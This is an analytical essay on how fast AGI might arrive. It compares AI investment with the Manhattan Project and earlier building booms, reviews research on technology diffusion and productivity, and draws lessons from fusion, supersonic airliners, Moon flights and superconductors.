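Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that 0.4 percent of American output, the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year, would now be about $122 billion a year. AI companies have passed that level without a national project. Goldman Sachs put American AI investment in 2026 at $581 billion, or 1.8 percent of output, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Investment Eyed At $1 Trillion In 2026* (2026). That share is four to five times the Manhattan Project's peak.

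Other estimates are larger. Analysts expected the biggest American cloud companies to invest $794 billion in 2026, but some of that money goes abroad and some has nothing to do with AI. Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026* (2026) explains that Goldman Sachs subtracted what the companies were already investing in 2022 and added other firms. Goldman Sachs acknowledges that its figure may count some hardware twice.

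In September, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimated in *Financing the AI Buildout* that American AI investment would average 3.6 percent of output a year from 2025 to 2032. His October revision put the average at about 3.2 percent, according to The Indian Express' *AI's trillion-dollar bet*. The table also includes his figures for earlier building booms, from CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*.

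| American programme | Share of national output in a year |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% |
| Apollo programme, peak year | 0.4% |
| Interstate highways, average | just over 1% |
| Telecoms from the mid-1990s, average | just over 1% |
| AI in 2026 | 1.8% |
| Railways in the late 1800s, average | 2.2% |
| AI from 2025 to 2032, projected average | 3.2% |

AI is closer in size to railways and telecoms than to the two government projects. Its financing also resembles that of the railways. The five largest investors were on course to spend more in 2026 than their operations brought in, so they increasingly depend on lenders. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the industry would need annual revenue of about $3.55 trillion by 2032 to earn a 10 percent return. OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $100 billion a year in September 2026, and revenue would have to grow by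 roughly 80 percent a year from that level to reach $3.55 trillion by 2032.

The main weakness in treating AI spending as a larger Manhattan Project is that AI budgets depend on customers and creditors, who could lose patience before anyone builds AGI, whereas Groves's budget depended on the war. Much of the AI money also pays for computers that run existing products, and rival companies spend a good deal of the rest duplicating each other's work. However, products that sell well can finance research for longer than most governments would.

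### Five differences and one likeness

In 2019 people were already calling for a Manhattan Project for AI. In an essay that year, *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina gave five reasons to distrust the comparison. The hard science behind the bomb was finished before the Manhattan Project began, and the goal was narrow and well defined. War and exile had gathered many of the best physicists in one country, where the government could put them to work on one task. The project spent money on a scale that only a rich state at war would. Everyone involved also feared that Hitler would get the bomb first.

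The argument about money no longer holds. Martin and Halina put the project's cost at about $30 billion in today's money and thought AI might attract that much worldwide over several decades. American companies invested nearly twenty times that amount in AI in 2026 alone. Expertise is still divided among competing companies, as Martin and Halina said. Commercial rivalry creates urgency, though probably not the kind that led physicists to move to a desert to work on the bomb.

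Their point about the goal still holds. Everyone at the Trinity test knew the bomb worked, but there is no agreed test for AGI, and researchers argue about what counts as general intelligence even in animals.

Their claim that very little nuclear physics remained to be done in 1942 is only partly right. The spending figures support it, but nobody had achieved a chain reaction when the project began, and plutonium's behaviour in 1944 forced Los Alamos to redesign its bomb. Martin and Halina also observe that nobody understands the principles behind intelligence. That is still largely true, and a reader of Barak's post compares modern AI to discovering fission before Newton. But engineers can sometimes build things they don't understand. Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines more than a century before anyone worked out the theory of heat engines, and language models improved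 greatly after 2019 without a theory of intelligence.

They accept the comparison with the bomb only for what happens after success. Some of the project's scientists urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan and warned of an arms race, but the government made the decision without them. For nearly everything else, Martin and Halina prefer a comparison with the electrical grid, which private companies built piece by piece amid disputes over who should control it. The grid is a good choice given how AI investment now looks, but it is no better than the bomb as a guide to when someone will build AGI.

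### When money can finish the job

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that if the American government had decided in 1932 to spend 4 percent of national output, or even 40 percent, on military uses of nuclear physics, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody could have said what to spend the money on. In 1942, officials could pay one group to enrich uranium, another to make plutonium and a third to design the explosives at the same time.

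Levin and Maas describe this change as growth in a problem's "surface area", meaning how many people can usefully work on it at once. They say a field has reached the "runway" when its surface area is large enough for a huge budget to finish the job within a few years. They propose six signs for judging whether AI has reached the runway, which the table applies to the bomb in 1942 and to AI in 2026.

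| Sign | The bomb in 1942 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A list of smaller problems that add up to the goal | Yes | No agreed list |
| A known relation between resources and results | Rough | Good for tasks that are easy to score, poor for others |
| Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights | Yes | Largely |
| Several approaches can proceed at once | Yes | Partly, since most companies use similar methods |
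| Quick feedback | No, because a small bomb won't explode | Quick in programming, slow in physical work |
| Insiders act as if the goal is near | Yes | Many do |

AI research gets better feedback than the bomb project did, but has a much worse list of the smaller problems it needs to solve. That list matters most, because without it a project can't know whether it has funded everything it needs.

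In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI had probably not reached the runway, and much of their evidence was about spending. OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million to train. No AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could have afforded that much. Levin and Maas argued that those companies would have been spending far more if they had believed AGI was within reach. They estimated that a project on the Manhattan scale would cost about $80 billion a year, which they considered effectively beyond private companies. Companies have since spent several times that, so by the same reasoning AI now looks much closer to the runway.

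The inference is weaker in this direction. A company can have good reasons to buy computers that are unrelated to AGI, such as customers waiting for its current product. Funders can also be wrong about how close a goal is. Between 1983 and 1993, the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year pursuing something like AGI through its Strategic Computing Initiative, and Levin and Maas think it misjudged how far away that goal was. They add that ten governments might attempt such a sprint, with nine starting too early and one succeeding.

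They also allow that AI may never have a runway, because one cheap discovery in mathematics or neuroscience might turn existing computers into AGI almost at once. In that case neither spending nor a list of solved problems would give much warning. They consider this unlikely because large scientific projects from the bomb to the human genome all ended in large-scale engineering. But those were all planned and funded as large projects, so they could hardly have ended any other way. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission without a large budget or a plan to find it.

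### The price of being first

Barak takes a different lesson from the cost of the bomb. He thinks the cost of reaching a technical goal falls exponentially over time, so the goal goes from impossible to very expensive to almost inevitable. The Manhattan Project was expensive mainly because it built the bomb at about the earliest moment anyone could have.

For example, suppose the bomb cost $2 billion in 1945 and the price halved every three years. It would have cost $8 billion in 1939, almost 9 percent of American output that year, and only $125 million in 1957, which many smaller countries could have afforded. On this view, 1945 is when a rich country at war could get the bomb. Barak guesses that without the project the bomb would have come several years later, and that several countries would then have built it at about the same time.

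The rule works better after a discovery than before it. The example implies a price for a bomb in 1936, when no sum would have bought one. After the discovery of fission, the cost was effectively a few billion dollars, and it did not fall quickly at first. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 with the help of stolen designs, and Wellerstein has seen estimates that its programme used about 600,000 people, slightly more than the American one. The Soviet programme was also rushed, so its size may reflect haste more than the labour a bomb requires. Poorer countries, including Pakistan, later built bombs too.

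AI fits the pattern in one respect, since a model as capable as GPT-3 now costs far less than $12 million to train. If AGI follows the same course, the companies spending 1.8 percent of American output may be paying extra to get it early, and others would get it soon after for less. Barak concludes that pauses would probably make little difference in the long run. But the rule can't be used to estimate what AGI would cost today, because nobody has built it.

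### Engineering or science

France, Britain, Germany and the United States all knew about fission in 1939. The US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) explains why only the United States built a bomb during the war. Germany occupied France in June 1940, Britain lacked the resources for a full programme while fighting for its survival, and the Germans made little progress. Once the basic science was public, the outcome depended on money, labour and organisation.

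If AI's remaining obstacles are engineering of this kind, the relevant part of the bomb's history is the three or four years after the government committed itself, and a budget larger than Groves's could bring AGI soon. If something as basic as fission is still missing, the 25 years from 1913 to 1938 are a better guide, and extra money may change little. Either could be true of AI in 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic has doubled its pace, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on longer research tasks in seven months, which both suggest that the remaining obstacles are engineering. But models need far more computation to learn than people do, which may mean that they lack some principle that brains use.

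AI also makes the distinction less clear. If AI systems can do original research, companies can pay for millions of attempts at a discovery at once, which nobody could do in 1932. Slow experiments would still limit progress in some fields.

Better evidence would come from forecasts that developers publish before they train a model. If developers could repeatedly predict how much a tenfold increase in computing would improve a model's performance on open-ended work, such as running a research project for a month, the remaining obstacles would look like engineering problems. If some necessary ability hardly improved after several such increases, that would suggest that some of the science is missing. Even a good forecasting record would not rule out a surprise like the one with plutonium.

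The forecasts would also need a known endpoint. Fermi could predict from his neutron counts when the Chicago pile would become critical because he knew from theory what pattern to look for. AI companies have many measures that rise just as steadily, but nobody knows what values would indicate AGI.

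## Whether new technologies now spread and pay off faster

Economists can count how many people use AI and for how long, though nobody can measure how far it is from AGI. They have similar counts for technologies going back to the spinning machines of the 1770s. If new technologies now spread several times faster than older ones did, the forty years that electric motors took to transform American factories may be a poor guide to AI. New technologies seem to reach people sooner than they used to, but there is much less evidence that the economic gains also come sooner.

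### How long technologies take to reach a country

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates adoption lags, the years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. Few countries recorded when their first steamship or telephone arrived, but many later recorded how much shipping or how many telephones they had, so the paper infers the lags from those later records. The average lag was 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries.

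Their method relies on the tendency of a technology's use to grow very fast just after it arrives, then more slowly, approaching a steady rate. In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) express the logarithm of use in terms of a country's income, a steady trend and a multiple of ln(t − T), where t is the current year and T is the year of arrival. The last term adds growth proportional to 1/(t − T). Suppose the multiple is 1. If a country's rail freight is growing 5 percentage points a year faster than income and the trend can explain, then 1/(t − T) is 0.05 and railways arrived 20 years ago. If the extra growth is only 2 points, they arrived 50 years ago.

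Comin and Hobijn estimated the trend and the multiple from American data, which they trusted most, and then looked for the arrival date that best fitted each other country's records. They date the invention of steamships to a 1788 patent and estimate that steamships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The formula fits Japan badly because the Second World War destroyed nearly all of its merchant fleet. Comin and Hobijn discarded the results in almost a third of all cases because the formula put the technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention.

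They also found that a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years sooner after its invention, on average. These lags shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the acceleration started long before the internet.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, with data up to 2023 for the newest. The average lag was 41 years. The table lists ten of the technologies. Its last column shows how heavily each is used in developing economies compared with rich ones, after adjusting for income and for when the technology arrived.

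| Technology | Invented | Average lag in years | Intensity of use in developing economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 117 | 86% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
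| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

If each country counts equally, the full list gives an average lag of about 55 years for technologies invented before 1950 and about 17 years for later ones. But part of that fall occurs because the data end in 2023. 4G appeared in 2009, so no country could show a lag of more than 14 years, and countries still without 4G aren't in the average. The 4G figures also count everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Fink and colleagues could use only 57 percent of their estimates, because of problems like those Comin and Hobijn had. Solar power and electric cars, which need a lot of expensive equipment, have been about as slow as technologies from the 1880s.

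The last column, which shows how intensively countries use a technology, matters more for AI than the lags do. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, introduced this measure because a country can get a technology early and still use little of it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies 53 percent as intensively as rich ones on average, though another calculation in the same study gives 44 percent. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrink by about 4 percent a year, halving in about 17 years. The differences closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

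By the first measure, AI has hardly any lag. Fink and colleagues report that Americans accounted for more than 70 percent of ChatGPT's traffic at its launch and about 25 percent a month later. If AI follows earlier technologies, countries will differ mostly in how much they use it.

### American households

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* looks at how long technologies took to reach American homes. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70 percent of households, and the telephone took about six. A line fitted through a range of household technologies falls from about 40 years for those of 1900 to about 17 years for those of 2000.

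Epoch AI included only technologies that eventually reached 70 percent of homes. It acknowledges this selection bias but doesn't think it changes the conclusion much. The bias may be larger for recent technologies because the data stop in 2005, so a product launched in 1990 could count only if it reached 70 percent within fifteen years. Even the internet was excluded. The true decline is therefore probably less steep than from 40 years to 17, though the early telephone did spread slowly.

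The time needed to reach the first 10 percent of homes did not fall, although adoption after that point sped up. On that trend, ChatGPT would have taken about 8 years to reach 10 percent and 10.5 years to reach 30 percent. Instead, 10 percent of Americans were using it every week in just under two years, and 30 percent about six months later. Epoch AI compares individuals with households, which if anything understates ChatGPT's speed, since a home counts as having a telephone even if only one person uses it.

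### How many people use AI

The most useful American surveys come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They copied the design of the government's main labour survey, which included questions about personal computers from 1984 and the internet from 2001, and asked nearly the same questions about generative AI. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reported that 39.4 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024. By comparison, about 20 percent of people used the internet after two years and about the same share used a PC after three, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*. The difference was smaller at work, and a later version of the economists' paper found that AI had spread through workplaces only about as fast as the PC.

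Bick and Blandin then took the survey abroad with other colleagues, questioning about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries in January and February 2026. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), they report that 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32 percent across six European countries. Britain had the highest European rate, at 36 percent, and Italy the lowest, at 26 percent.

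Generative AI use in the United States has kept rising. St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) puts use at 62 percent among adults and 45 percent among workers in May 2026. Comparing the 62 percent with the original 39.4 percent for August 2024 overstates the growth, because the official series by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, now gives 44.6 percent for that month.

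Surveys of firms produce a confusing range of estimates of AI adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025.

| What the survey measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of firms that use AI | 18% |
| Share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI | 78% |

All three could be right. Suppose a town has nine firms that don't use AI, with ten workers each, and one firm with 400 workers, half of whom use it. Then 10 percent of the town's firms use AI, 41 percent of its workers do, and 82 percent work at a firm that does. The United States is a little like that town, since firms with at least 250 employees make up under 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers.

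Estimates of AI adoption also depend on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and a little under 10 percent said yes. It then asked about use in any business function, and 17 percent said yes. Around the time of the change, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* cited a fall of one percentage point on the older question as a sign of weak demand. That concern was premature, since 24 percent of businesses used AI by October 2026. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) tracks three surveys of AI use at work, and one of them recently showed a decline.

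### From use to output

A worker who asks a chatbot to tidy one email a week and a programmer who uses AI all day both count as users. To distinguish between them, Bick, Blandin and Deming also ask people how many hours they use AI at work and how many more hours they would have needed without it. The figures below come from *Does generative AI save time at work?* on The FRED Blog.

| United States | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
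|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which people used AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours that AI saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Between those two dates, AI models improved enormously and people used them for more of the day, yet the time saved for each hour of use fell slightly, from about 0.39 hours to 0.35. That fits the view that habits and organisation are the main obstacle, but people are guessing how much time they save, and newer users may be less skilled. The measure can also miss large savings. Bick and colleagues' international survey offered "more than 4 hours" as the top answer and counted it as five hours, so someone whose AI agents did thirty hours of work in a week would barely affect the average.

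If workers had turned all the time they saved into output, a 2.2 percent saving would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT's launch. That is more than steam added to British productivity growth in the twenty years when it contributed most. Many workers probably don't turn all the saved time into output, however. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries, which found that 69 percent of firms used AI but 89 percent had seen no effect on productivity over three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the following three years, though 60 percent expected no effect.

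People also seem to have fitted AI into their existing jobs without changing the jobs much. The St. Louis Fed found that more than 40 percent of tasks had an AI adoption rate of at least 20 percent among the workers who do them, but fewer than 3 percent had a rate of at least 50 percent. Exposure scores, which predict AI use from the kind of work people do, suggest that 61 percent of medical secretaries should be using it, but only about 17 percent do, perhaps because they handle private records. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that use rose from 56 percent in 2024 to 86 percent in 2026 among small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, but only 15 percent had fully built AI into their main operations. Those owners had chosen to take a business course, so the average small firm has probably done less.

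Employers seem to have a large influence on whether workers use AI. In the international survey, among workers who had neither training nor tools from their employer, 47 percent used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10 percent if it didn't. Differences in encouragement account statistically for about 80 percent of the gap in AI use between American and European workers. Encouragement costs less and takes less time than rebuilding a factory, which could help AI spread faster. But employers may encourage AI mainly where it is already useful, and Bick and colleagues don't claim to have shown that encouragement causes the difference.

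### What the productivity statistics show

American output per hour has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6 percent in the headline is one quarter's growth at an annual rate, and the increase over the whole year was 2.1 percent. *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), in the Polish newspaper Parkiet, gives growth of 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025. Productivity therefore grew fastest in 2024, when fewer people were using AI, so something else must explain much of that year's growth.

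Comparing industries is more informative than comparing years. In US industries where the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher, productivity grew about 2.9 percentage points more between late 2022 and late 2025, relative to each industry's earlier trend. Bick and colleagues found a similar pattern in Europe. They also found that the European industries that now use the most AI had not already been growing faster from 2015 to 2019.

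This is the best evidence so far that AI is raising measured productivity, but the effect looks too large. AI users report saving about 6 percent of their working hours, so ten more users per hundred workers should save about 0.6 percent of an industry's hours, a fifth of the 2.9 points. Either workers greatly underestimate what AI does for them, or the industries that adopted it were doing well for other reasons, such as heavy investment in software. Bick and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused the gains.

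### Goldman's comparison with the PC

In July 2026, Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs used the history of the PC to estimate when larger gains from AI might appear. Peng compared American industries that invested in computing and communications equipment and found the J-curve that economists expect when firms have to reorganise (described in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*). Productivity growth was slightly lower for four years and roughly unchanged for the next four. Statistically significant gains appeared only after year eight and peaked in year twelve at about 0.6 percentage points.

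If ChatGPT's launch in 2022 corresponds to the PC's in 1981, the payoff from AI would begin around 2030 at the earliest and peak around 2034. The productivity boom that people associate with the PC took longer to show up in national figures, about 15 years, which would correspond to 2037 for AI.

Goldman Sachs estimates that each dollar firms spent on equipment required at least $1.70 of other investment, such as software, data systems and redesigning work. Firms did not spend heavily on reorganisation until the mid-1990s, and the industries that gained most were those that redesigned their work, rather than the first to buy computers. Lichtenberg reports that spending on AI hardware is now rising faster than spending on computing equipment did at the same stage, while spending on reorganisation seems to be rising more slowly. Official statistics may miss some of the reorganisation.

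The drop from about forty years for electricity to fifteen for the PC is weak evidence that payoffs are getting faster, because the PC was a late version of a technology from the 1940s and the fifteen years leave out most of the wait. ChatGPT was also a late version of an older technology. Goldman's comparison is more useful as a warning about the size of the reorganisation than as a forecast of when the payoff will come. It also assumes that people will reorganise at the speed of the 1990s, which those who expect AI to help with that work would dispute.

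### Phones and networks that already existed

People could try ChatGPT in 2022 by opening a web page, while using the internet in 1995 usually meant buying a computer and a modem first. In an interview with The Harvard Gazette, Deming called computers and the internet "base layers" for generative AI and said they were one reason it spread so quickly. Comparing how fast technologies spread after launch therefore attributes to AI some of the speed that came from decades of other people's investment in cables, phone masts and handsets.

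Epoch AI notes that Threads, a social network that Meta launched to existing Instagram users, and the game *Pokémon Go* may have reached 100 million people even faster than ChatGPT did. It also notes that half of eligible iPhones moved to a new version of Apple's operating system within about five weeks. Once the network exists, new software can spread in weeks whether or not it has a large effect on the economy.

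The head start is still an advantage. People can try AI without waiting for a phone company, whereas American factories spent years waiting for power companies. But the head start helps most when a person first tries the tool, and much less when a hospital has to decide who is responsible for an AI's mistake. It doesn't help where AI needs new equipment, such as robots. For those uses, solar panels and electric cars may be better precedents than 4G.

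### What would settle it by 2030

The share of work hours that AI saves is a better test than the number of users, which both sides expect to keep growing. If that share keeps rising by the same amount each year, it will reach about 3.6 percent by mid-2030. A figure near that, with most workers using AI every week, would support the view that the gains will take decades. A figure of 10 percent or more would mean that the gains had sped up sharply.

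Productivity growth is a weaker test, because one good year proves little and modest gains by 2030, such as an extra half a percentage point a year, would fit the PC's timetable. Growth of 4 percent a year for several years would be too fast for that timetable and hard to explain without AI. Weak growth until 2030 would be strong evidence against forecasts that AI will do most research and office work before then, but little evidence against a payoff in the mid-2030s.

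Knowing which firms gain first would also help. If the gains go mainly to firms that spent years redesigning their work, AI is following the path of the electric motor and the PC. If firms that changed little become much more productive within months of a new model's release, better AI is removing the obstacles by itself. Surveys of workers may miss the second case, because employees can't report the hours saved by an AI agent that does a whole job alone. Economists would have to look at those firms' output and employment.

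## Technologies that stalled after a promising start

The electric motor and the personal computer were slow to produce large benefits, but both eventually did. Other technologies looked just as promising and then stalled, and they seldom come up in arguments about AI. Four of the best known are fusion power, supersonic airliners, crewed flights to the Moon and high-temperature superconductors. They stalled for different reasons, so studying them can help identify what could stall AI.

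### Fusion power

Fusion joins light nuclei, usually two heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium. The United States set off a large fusion explosion in 1952, and by then several governments were trying to control the reaction. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would succeed within two decades.

Fusion fuel has to reach about 150 million degrees Celsius, a temperature at which it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Most machines use magnetic fields to keep the plasma off the walls, but it is turbulent and can collapse within a thousandth of a second. Physicists measure progress by Q, the fusion power divided by the power that heats the plasma. Grout's *Fusion Energy* reports that JET, a European machine in England, reached a Q of 0.67 in 1997. It puts the Q that a commercial plant needs at about 40.

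The target is so high because a power plant loses energy at several stages. If its heaters deliver 50 megawatts to the plasma and lose about half their electricity on the way, they need 100 megawatts. At a Q of 1, the plasma gives off 100 megawatts of heat, including the 50 that went in. A steam turbine turns about 40 percent of that heat into electricity, so the plant makes 40 megawatts after using 100. If pumps and refrigeration take another 8 percent of the fusion power, the plant needs a Q of 5 just to cover its own needs. At a Q of 40, it has about 560 megawatts to sell.

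In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had put in, though the lasers drew roughly a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the pellet released. No other machine had matched that result by August 2026, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a blog post for the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems. JET's record for total energy is 69 megajoules (Portfolio, *Évtizedek óta ígérik*, 2026), less than an American home uses in a day.

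Investors are nevertheless more hopeful than they have been for decades. Private fusion companies raised about $4.5 billion in the year to July 2026, and about 70 percent of them expect commercial fusion electricity by the 2030s (Banks, 2026, *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*). The fusion company Helion has a contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. But *La fusión nuclear acelera impulsada por la inversión privada* (ABC Color, 2026) puts large-scale use between 2040 and 2050, nearly a century after the research began.

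### Supersonic airliners

Forecasts at a 1967 airline industry conference put the market for supersonic airliners at 1,250 between 1972 and 1978, as FlightGlobal recounts. The British-French Concorde first flew in March 1969, two months after the Soviet Tu-144. According to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*, the Tu-144 began carrying passengers only in November 1977, and the Soviet Union grounded it soon after an emergency landing the next year.

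Concorde entered service in 1976 and crossed the Atlantic in three and a half hours instead of seven. Its makers built 20 and sold 14, all to the state-owned airlines of Britain and France. The Congressional Research Service's *Supersonic Passenger Flights* lists reasons for its commercial failure: Concorde used almost three times as much fuel per passenger mile as slower aircraft, tickets cost about twice the ordinary first-class fare, and it often flew less than half full. The airlines could not make steady profits even though the two governments had paid to develop the aircraft. A crash in 2000 killed 113 people, demand for air travel fell after the attacks of September 2001, and Concorde stopped flying in 2003.

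Noise was the other problem. An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along the ground, which people hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the US government subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for six months. At first 91 percent of residents thought they could put up with the noise, but by the end only 73 percent did, and more than 5,000 people filed damage claims, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land.

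The ban on flying over land probably mattered less than the cost. According to Aviation Week's *Concorde Prototypes In Production (1967)* (2015), British and French officials expected to sell 350 Concordes by 1980, or up to 40 percent fewer if countries barred them from flying over land. Even the lowest forecast, 210, was fifteen times the number that airlines bought.

The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposed to lift the agency's ban and let an airliner fly at any speed if its boom raised the pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about an eighteenth of Concorde's. Pilots could meet the limit by choosing a speed and height at which the air bends the boom upward before it reaches the ground, but this works only at speeds slightly above the speed of sound. The American company Boom Supersonic has 130 orders and pre-orders for a new airliner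 and first ran the core of its engine in November 2026. The core will be used first in generators for AI data centres. The airliner was due in 2029, but New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) reports that it may be a year or two late.

### Crewed flights to the Moon

Twelve people walked on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972, and nobody has since. In 1969 a task force under Vice President Spiro Agnew suggested that Americans could land on Mars as early as the 1980s. Instead, NASA cancelled its last three planned Moon landings in 1970.

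The Apollo technology worked, landing astronauts on the Moon in six of seven attempts. But the United States had gone there to beat the Soviet Union, and once it had won, neither the government nor anyone else wanted to pay for many more visits.

NASA (2026) plans to test new landers in Earth orbit in 2027 and to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028, 56 years after the last landing. Outside experts doubt the date, according to Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026). The motive is again partly a race, this time with China, which aims to land people by 2030. NASA has also had to recover lost skills, and the manager of its Moon programme describes the agency as "rebuilding our core competencies".

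### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only when it is very cold. After 75 years of research, the record stood at 23 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM in Zurich, found a ceramic that worked at about 35 degrees. Early the next year other physicists reached 93 degrees, warm enough to cool the material with liquid nitrogen, which is much cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed. *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) equates the jump to about 150 years of progress at the earlier rate. Newspapers promised levitating trains and power lines that lost no energy.

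But the new materials are brittle, so manufacturers can't draw them into wire as they do copper. Current also passes poorly between crystal grains unless the grains line up. Manufacturers eventually learned to grow a thin film of ceramic with well-aligned grains on metal tape, but they took about twenty years to make the tape in long lengths, and it still costs far more than copper. By 2026 the tape carried power in a few city cables, while most hospital scanners still used older superconductors that need colder temperatures. Its best customers may turn out to be fusion companies such as Commonwealth, which use it in their magnets.

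### Four kinds of obstacle

| | Physics | Cost | Lack of demand | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | Main obstacle | Unknown until a plant runs | No | Minor |
| Supersonic airliners | Drag and sonic booms | Main obstacle | At Concorde's fares | Bans over land |
| Crewed Moon flights | No | Very high | Main obstacle | No |
| High-temperature superconductors | Brittle, misaligned crystals | Expensive tape | Older materials often suffice | No |

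Today's AI systems are far from any known natural limit, but progress could still stall, as it did with fusion power. No law of nature forbids it, and physicists knew that the reaction worked, but they found it much harder to control than they had expected. AI researchers could have the same trouble with some ability that AGI needs, such as learning a new job from a few examples. People might miss the problem if another measure improved quickly. The temperature at which superconductors work rose by 150 years' worth of progress almost at once, but engineers also needed a wire they could bend and afford. A model's test scores could jump in the same way while it stayed too unreliable to work alone.

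Cost is a more immediate risk. Concorde was twice as fast as its rivals, but few passengers thought the hours saved were worth the fare. If each new generation of AI costs much more to develop and most customers are content with an older, cheaper model, developers will struggle to pay for the next one. But the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly, which never happened with supersonic travel.

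AI products in general seem unlikely to stall for lack of demand, because so many people already pay for them. The most ambitious AI research seems more likely to, because its investors could withdraw as suddenly as Congress lost interest in the Moon.

Regulators stopped supersonic flight over land because the booms disturbed people who gained nothing from the flights. The FAA wrote in 1973 that it wanted to prevent booms and did not object to speed itself, yet its ban was still in force 53 years later. AI can also harm people who don't use it, and a serious accident could lead to rules that last for decades. But a ban in one country would hold AI back less than the bans held back Concorde, which needed permission from the countries along its routes. Rules are more likely to restrict particular uses of AI, such as medicine, than to stop it everywhere.

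### Hopeful and doubtful forecasts

The most quoted failed forecast about nuclear power dates from 1954, when Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), finds no evidence for the claim by Strauss's defenders that he was thinking of fusion, which the Atomic Energy Commission was studying in secret. In the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*, Wellock points out that the rest of the speech was about fission, and that when Strauss was asked about ordinary reactors a few days later, he said such power might be "close at hand". When Strauss discussed fusion in 1955, he correctly called it a very long-range prospect.

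Strauss was speaking for himself, and the power industry thought he was wrong. One utility president called the idea a myth, because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel were a fifth of the bill, for example, free fuel would still leave the customer paying the other four-fifths. Reactors worked, as Strauss expected, but they became more expensive to build, and the growth of nuclear power levelled off.

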